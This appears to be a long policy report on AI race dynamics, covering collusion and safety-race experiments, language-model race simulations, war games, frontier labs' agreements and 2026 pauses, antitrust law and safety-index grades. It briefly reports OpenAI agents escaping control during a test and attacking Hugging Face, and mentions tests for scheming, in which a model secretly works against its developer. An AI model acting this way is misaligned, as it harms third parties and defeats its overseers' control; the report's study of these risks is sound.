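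Communication affected prices more than the number of firms did. Eight firms that could exchange messages kept prices slightly higher than two firms that couldn't. All 24 groups charged more once they could talk, and groups of four gained the most. Messages help firms settle on one price and reassure each other that everyone will charge it, although in theory they should not change the incentive to cheat, because nobody can enforce the firms' promises.

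The theoretical condition for sustaining a high price is a poor guide to the number of developers at which agreement fails. With a five-in-six chance of another round, it implies that groups of up to six can sustain a high price and groups of eight cannot. In the experiment, groups of four that did not talk sold at almost nothing, while groups of eight that talked sold at an average price of 55.

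Smaller groups still did better when they could talk, but the evidence for this is weaker. With only six groups of each size, and large differences between them, only groups of two and groups of eight differed significantly from each other. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, repeated the comparison for two, four and six firms that chose quantities instead of prices. Two firms again colluded more easily than larger groups when firms could not talk, but when they could, the number of firms made no significant difference.

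The table's last column may matter more for AI than the average prices. Once the price had fallen, large groups hardly ever returned to full agreement, even though they could discuss it before every round. A pair was about twenty times as likely as a group of eight to return to the full price in the next round. If AI developers behave like these groups, having few of them may help most after a breach, when those that kept the agreement must decide whether to try again.

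The effect of early communication may also last after it ends. In a separate test, Fonseca and Normann let six groups of four talk at first and then stopped them from talking. These groups averaged 67 in the silent phase, compared with 6 for groups that began in silence. The difference is large, but with so few groups it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). It suggests that developers who start cooperating while there are few of them could continue under worse conditions, although none of these groups had to admit a new member.

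### People in a two-player AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied a race between two players, each in the role of a technology company. Unlike a price war, this race could make a company's product dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 completed the experiment and 338 entered the main analysis.

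In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who went further won 100 units, worth 2 pounds, and tied players split the prize.

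Only the winner risked a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average under the rules, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units. But if both always choose Unsafe at that maximum risk, each can expect only 7 units.

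Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in a public preregistration that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, but players chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of decisions in both groups. One possible reason is that a single unsafe move could win the race at either level of risk. People's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

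The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other two groups is barely significant in a simple comparison and not significant in the main statistical models, which adjust for the players' backgrounds. The groups also played at different times and differed in composition. South Africans made up 69 per cent of players in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

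After the failed predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one model, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. The link was weaker in the type of analysis they had preregistered, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again. Models that don't separate these cases suggest that, if anything, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly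 more often. Unsafe moves also put a player ahead, so it is hard to tell whether a player's position affected their choices or only reflected them.

If people do answer one unsafe move with another, a single reckless developer could make careful ones less careful. Restraint could also spread, as in the race models where a rival slows down in response. But the experiment always had two players, so it can't show whether three or six would race harder than two.

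### Language models in races of up to five

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) did vary the number of players, but used language models instead of people. It isn't fully independent of the human experiment, since Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both. Two small OpenAI models raced against copies of themselves in groups of three, four and five. There were 180 races, ten for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

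| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models made the largest share of unsafe choices with four players, but the difference between the models was far larger than the difference between group sizes for either model. Pham and colleagues found that adding players had no uniform effect.

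Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs changed with group size. When everyone chooses Safe, each player earns a third of a unit per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses a fifth of a unit in a group of five. Adding players therefore made caution less profitable, and it also made the description of the game longer. The researchers also ran two-player races, but under different conditions from the larger groups.

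Language models also may not understand such a game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race in only 22 per cent of cases and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17 per cent. They didn't give this test to the two OpenAI models.

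The instructions affected behaviour much more than the number of players did. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest difference between group sizes was 11 points.

Language models are poor substitutes for people in this game. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the average share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for one of Google's Gemini models, compared with 56 per cent for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to people at 54 per cent, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. People also differed from one another much more than copies of most models did.

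### War games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of transformative AI, conceived by Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early test events with between 3 and 70 participants. A game usually has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and lasts four to five hours. The teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each turn, they assign research talent to new technologies and use money or influence in other ways, and a facilitator helps decide the results.

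*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Unlike in the laboratory games, teams playing governments and companies could bargain with each other, change their aims and try moves the designers didn't expect. Races between the teams repeatedly made the situation less stable. International cooperation was crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe, and companies' interests were often hard to reconcile with those of their countries.

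The games are good at revealing problems that a simple model leaves out, such as a company that wants an agreement while its government doesn't. They are weak evidence about what causes a race to go badly. The facilitators didn't assign groups at random to play with few or many developers, and organisers may add a company when more people turn up. If games with more developers went worse, the cause could be the extra developers, the extra people or chance. The facilitators also influenced the games whose patterns they later described.

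Besides research, the stated aims of CSER's *Intelligence Rising* include making transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials, company staff and students, and teaching them lessons from the literature on AI governance. That literature already contained many warnings about races, and a game designed to teach them can't provide independent evidence that they are right.

### From players to companies

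The students in the pricing game earned an average of 13.71 pounds, and players in the two-player race could win at most 5 pounds on top of a fixed payment of 2 pounds. Some AI companies hope to earn hundreds of billions, and some of their leaders believe that a mistake could kill everyone. Larger stakes might make the companies more careful or more determined to win, but researchers can't ethically put participants' lives at risk to find out.

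The two-player race experiment also couldn't test whether people become more careful when their own recklessness would hurt everyone, because a setback cost only the winner money. The models of catastrophic races and much of the case for a common rule depend on this shared harm.

In these laboratory games, everyone knew which choice was safe, how dangerous the other one was and what their rivals had just done, whereas AI developers disagree about all three. A company can run a secret training project or test a model less thoroughly than it claims, and its rivals may not find out for months. A company may also believe that its own approach is the safe one, so two companies could break an agreement without either thinking it had cheated.

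Companies also have boards, investors and employees who may want different things. A chief executive who wants to slow down may lose the investors' support, and one who wants to go faster may lose the safety staff. The students in the experiments faced none of these pressures. Competition authorities also normally forbid the kind of conversation about prices that helped the students so much, and developers may worry that talks about slowing down would look similar.

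The largest gap is that, as in the formal models, no new players entered partway through, so no group that had learned to cooperate had to deal with a newcomer. An experiment could test how such a group would react by adding players halfway through a race, letting the players talk, and making one player's setback harm everyone.

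## Whether the leading developers have coordinated

The argument for short timelines assumes that a few developers can agree on caution more easily than many. Only a few companies have led AI development since 2023, so their record tests this assumption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often joined by Meta and xAI, have funded shared research, signed the same commitments and accepted some outside checks, but they have never agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

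### What they had agreed by 2025

The leading developers had an early chance to coordinate in March 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

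In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members support a fund for independent safety research and have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). They have published very little about how the arrangement works, so outsiders can't tell how much they share. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

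OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour in 2025. Felstead expects two companies working directly together to cooperate more closely than they could through a forum, because they can exchange practical expertise and make binding commitments. They could, for example, commit to pausing development if a model crosses an agreed safety threshold.

Sixteen companies made a weaker promise of this kind at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Z.ai, then called Zhipu. Each promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, how it would measure severe risks and what level of risk it would find intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. However, each company sets its own level and decides for itself whether a model has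 crossed it.

Only some of the signers kept their promise to publish policies by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did, xAI had a draft, and some of the others had nothing. The only penalty for being late was criticism. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not sign.

### The pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, before the year's most serious accidents, OpenAI's leaders supported the idea of an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) argued that such cooperation was important because the incentives of commercial and national competition were "hard to escape". In the same plan, they aimed for AI systems to do a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

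In July, employees of AI companies called for similar preparations in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it.

That month OpenAI lost control of a group of its agents during a test, and they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, slowing other development and stopping work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its pause in reinforcement learning for deployment lasted two weeks. Anthropic also had accidents, and it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber skills and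 suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Each company paused because of its own accidents and could resume whenever it chose. The companies had no agreement to pause, so rivals that carried on weren't breaking one.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed something closer to an agreement. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, the one step it could take alone.

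Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman pledged that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding progress from rivals makes restraint harder.

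Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, did not endorse the call. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to make their models behave, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he distinguished between giving up on better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. ETV Bharat reported that he also cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety concerns.

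The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were hostile at first. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Later in September, after further incidents, OpenAI again stopped training its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI again made the decision on its own, though Altman had by then publicly agreed that the whole industry should slow down.

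### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to check that the company fixes any problems. The accord is one page long and creates no enforceable duties, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Trump called it morally binding. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't address the speed of development, so in his model it wouldn't slow the race.

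The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signers and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relayed the White House's account:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models don't enter digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
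- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

So none of these deadlines had passed by early December. The government may later make the Accord compulsory, since the White House was considering binding rules when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei's November essay also set out principles for legislation, which thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes as five elements that Amodei considers a minimum.

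The table compares the main joint acts with the eight developers that were within ten points of the best model in June 2026.

| Joint act | Who joined | Who stayed out, of the eight | Kept? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research and information: Frontier Model Forum, from 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | xAI, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | Hard to tell, since few details are public | None known; sharing is voluntary |
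| Common promises: Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Z.ai | Alibaba, Moonshot | In part | Public criticism |
| Outside checks: embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | The other six, at least in September | Too early to judge | None |
| Controls and audits: White House Accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | First deadline is 31 December 2026 | None |
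| A common limit on speed | Nobody | All eight | – | – |

### What competition law allows

The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei acknowledged some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. In the United States the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal whatever their benefits, and judge others by their overall effect on competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The pauses of 2026 didn't raise this problem because they were unilateral and involved no agreement.

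In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would make buildings less safe. An AI company would therefore have to show more than a sincere fear of accidents to defend an agreement with its rivals under antitrust law.

Companies have more freedom to share safety information. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical details of cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as long as companies didn't also share prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that developers could probably share information about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences on the same terms. Discussing training budgets, capabilities and release dates is riskier, but developers would need to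 discuss them to agree on a pace of development.

Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspected that they wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

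Short of an exemption, the Justice Department can review a planned agreement in advance and state whether it would challenge it, or the agencies can publish new guidance. Neither option protects a company from private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can collect three times the loss. The risk is real, since someone sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after Amodei's essay (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*). The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces these risks for companies that do research together, but it was not written for companies that agree to do less research.

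Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who thought the companies had harmed their own case by talking about going slower when they could have proposed common safety procedures and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and so helps competition.

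A common standard can also make companies less careful. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree to do no more than a safety standard requires.

The small number of leading developers may weaken their legal position. If two or three companies control most of the frontier, an agreement among them affects most of the competition there, and critics can more easily call it a cartel. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has already accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being a duopoly and wanting to form a cartel.

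A law that limits every developer would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But in mid-November the legal question was still open enough that contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

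### Verification, investors and outsiders

An agreement on speed also needs a definition of speed that someone can check. A cap on computing power is the easiest to measure, but it would loosen as algorithms improve. A cap on capability would avoid this, but evaluators would have to test models that companies haven't released.

Embedded evaluators could do that and also reduce the legal problem. An evaluator could see a company's training plans and report whether the company had kept within a limit, without showing the plans to its rivals. Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example. But a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, and is most likely to do so when it wants to break the limit.

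Investors make it hard for a company to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in the summer of 2026, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, according to Clubic. xAI had raised 20 billion dollars to expand faster, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Holland & Knight also lists managers' legal duties to their shareholders among the risks of a pacing agreement.

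A joint slowdown might suit the same investors better, since it would preserve the leaders' positions and reduce their spending. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Karpf agreed with him about the danger of commercial competition but objected to letting the industry police itself. A company in Anthropic's position would have a reason to support a common limit whether or not it cared about safety, so its support is weak evidence about its motives.

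The last obstacle is that companies outside the agreement could catch up. Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China, and he supports tighter controls on chips, stronger protection against theft and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures might reassure American companies that they can slow down without being overtaken. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to see the plan as an attempt to hold China back, which makes a wider agreement harder to reach.

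### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held talks about AI in May 2026, their first since 2024. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

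The next exchange took place at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before he left that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, spread good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

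Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that this was a change for a president who had refused to slow the technology down, but that he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when they would apply. At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they still disagreed about American restrictions on chips.

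None of the agreements announced so far would limit the speed of development. The incident channel could still be useful if the governments later agreed to a limit, because each would need a way to question the other about a suspected breach.

### Was the number of developers the obstacle?

The events of September support part of the case for a small group, since thirty companies could hardly have moved as quickly. The heads of the three companies that had traded the lead since GPT-4 endorsed some form of slowdown within hours of one another. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, five of the eight developers near the frontier signed the same document.

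A small group can also spread good practices without an agreement. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He claimed that once a few have done so, the companies almost always become more interested in those practices. thezvi likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race by racing itself, and that it could set a good example from second place.

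The same record supports a much less hopeful reading. There was one clear leader in 2023 and two or three since, yet no binding limit has resulted. There is also no sign yet that the calls to slow down have worked. The best score on Artificial Analysis's index rose by seven points in the month to late November 2026, although the companies may have done much of the work on those models before September.

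Competition law can explain why the companies signed no joint limit in 2026, especially since the president also opposed a slowdown, but it can't explain why the rest of their coordination was so weak. The law didn't keep xAI out of the Frontier Model Forum, and it wasn't the reason the Seoul signers set their own thresholds instead of letting an outside body do it. The companies signed the Accord at the White House, where they had little to fear from competition authorities, and still accepted no penalties. Where they were free to bind themselves, they mostly made promises they could withdraw, which suggests that incentives were at least as large an obstacle as the law.

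The number of parties seems to affect how much they can agree on. The Seoul promises had the most signers and let each company set its own terms, while only two companies tested each other's models. But having few parties isn't enough. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 without announcing any limit on the speed of AI development, even though only the United States and China were involved.

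If a common rule has to come from legislation, the number of developers matters less, because a legislature doesn't need every company's consent, and the time available matters more. Amodei warned that laws can take a long time to pass while AI advances quickly. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, Congress has about a year at most to pass a limit, and the US and Chinese governments have no longer than that to extend it to China. If it arrives in 2035, they have much more time, but the rule will probably have to bind Chinese developers that are closer to the leading developers than they are now.

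## Safety practices of incumbents and entrants

The argument for short timelines also depends on today's leaders being more careful than the companies that would replace them. Nobody can observe the developers of 2045 yet, but the companies just behind the leaders in 2026 are a rough sample of those that might join them. Comparing the safety practices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with those of Meta, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers gives some idea of how a change of leaders would affect safety.

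### How nine developers score

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The table shows four of the domains. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. The last column comes from the companies' own releases, not the index.

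| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety | Weights of its best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B−, published | C+ | B+ | D+ | Closed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+, published | C+ | B− | D+ | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C, published | C+ | B− | D | Closed |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C−, published | D+ | D+ | F | Closed since April 2026 |
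| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D−, none published | F | D | F | Open |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | D−, none published | F | D | F | Some open |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D, published | D− | D | F | Closed |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F, none published | F | D− | F | Open |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F, none published | F | D− | F | Some open |

The three leaders average 2.3 points, and the other six average about 0.75. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked the same three clearly ahead.

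In a safety framework, a developer describes which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what safeguards they would require. The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They praised Meta's analysis of threats but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. xAI has set some danger thresholds but has no procedure for deciding on release when a model crosses one.

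The leaders' advantage in testing is larger. All three leaders document how they try to draw dangerous capabilities out of a model before release, partly by testing versions trained to help without refusing. Reviewers praised OpenAI in particular for the range of risks it covers, and one reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Meta has begun to test more, internally and with outsiders. xAI published no results on whether its model could automate AI research, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess at Mistral or the three Chinese companies.

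Even the leading companies' safety tests have large gaps. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Google and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff were using the model widely before outsiders finished testing it.

Developers usually report test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Google's system cards are somewhat less detailed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic is the only one of the nine developers to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how it wants them to behave. OpenAI publishes such a description, xAI publishes some of its instructions, and the other six publish neither.

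Mistral told AFP that the index didn't suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is a fair complaint about some indicators, because a company that lets people download a model can't stop them from removing its safeguards. But the company can still test the model before release, and this matters more when it can't withdraw the model afterward. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment, and OpenAI may retrain the model during testing as an attacker would.

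An older assessment supports the general order but makes Google's place less certain. In July 2025 the non-profit SaferAI, which rates only published frameworks, gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. These ratings aren't fully independent of the index, since the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks.

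The grades for existential safety are the most relevant to transformative AI because they cover a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+, so even the leaders are far from what the reviewers would consider safe. The leaders scored above the rest mainly because they have done more research and supported more outside researchers, not because the reviewers found their plans credible.

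### What grades and policies can't show

The index relies mostly on public documents and on a survey that only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Z.ai answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just publishes little about it. It also can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft. A company scores higher if it answers the survey or endorses a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised, so it can lose points for disagreeing with the institute or not answering its survey.

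Chinese companies' safety practices may look worse than they are because the companies deal with risk mainly through regulators instead of public promises. Chinese law requires them to register algorithms, assess security before releasing a service and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. These duties may produce precautions that never appear in an English-language policy. But no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, such as loss of control, so the law doesn't make up for the companies' lack of frameworks for those risks.

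A published framework doesn't prove that a company will follow it when doing so is expensive. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so the company has to judge whether a model has crossed one. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders make the final decision. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

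The sacrifices a company has made for safety are better evidence. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It also released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations when it could have sold it widely. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, though OpenAI adopted it only after an accident. The three leading companies have also yielded to pressure elsewhere, and since 2024 they and Meta have all reversed earlier bans on military use.

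### How competition weakened the leaders' promises

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It promised to strengthen its safeguards if its models reached a new level of danger, and to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

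Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, those others would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high either. US policymakers had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company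 to achieve alone. For example, protecting a model from the most capable intelligence services would probably require government help.

These reasons are plausible, but the formal models only partly support them. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone still lowers the risk of catastrophe. But all developers in that model are equally careful, whereas Anthropic fears falling behind careless ones. This concern is closer to Polborn's model, in which the most reckless developer sets the pace for everyone.

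Anthropic replaced the old promise with narrower ones about *highly capable* models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
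- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither of Anthropic's promises covers a close race with a careless competitor. Leads have been short since 2024, so Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead for the first promise to apply, and one careless rival near the front would release it from the second. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

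The new policy adds some accountability. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the reports on its most capable models and publish their disagreements. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. Outsiders will therefore know more about the risks Anthropic takes, but they can't rely on the company to stop taking them.

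People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether it broke its word. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a stronger impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic staff had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Whoever is right, people who counted on an unconditional pause were mistaken, and the case for trusting incumbents depends on such promises.

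According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a high-risk system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards could achieve less. For example, if anyone can already download a model that helps with a cyberattack, a second such model adds little danger.

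OpenAI can use this exception only if it confirms that the rival's release has really changed the risk, judges that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't add much to that risk, announces the change publicly, and remains more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak if the rival has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the exception may not last.

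The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say Google and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the companies' system of voluntary pledges had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

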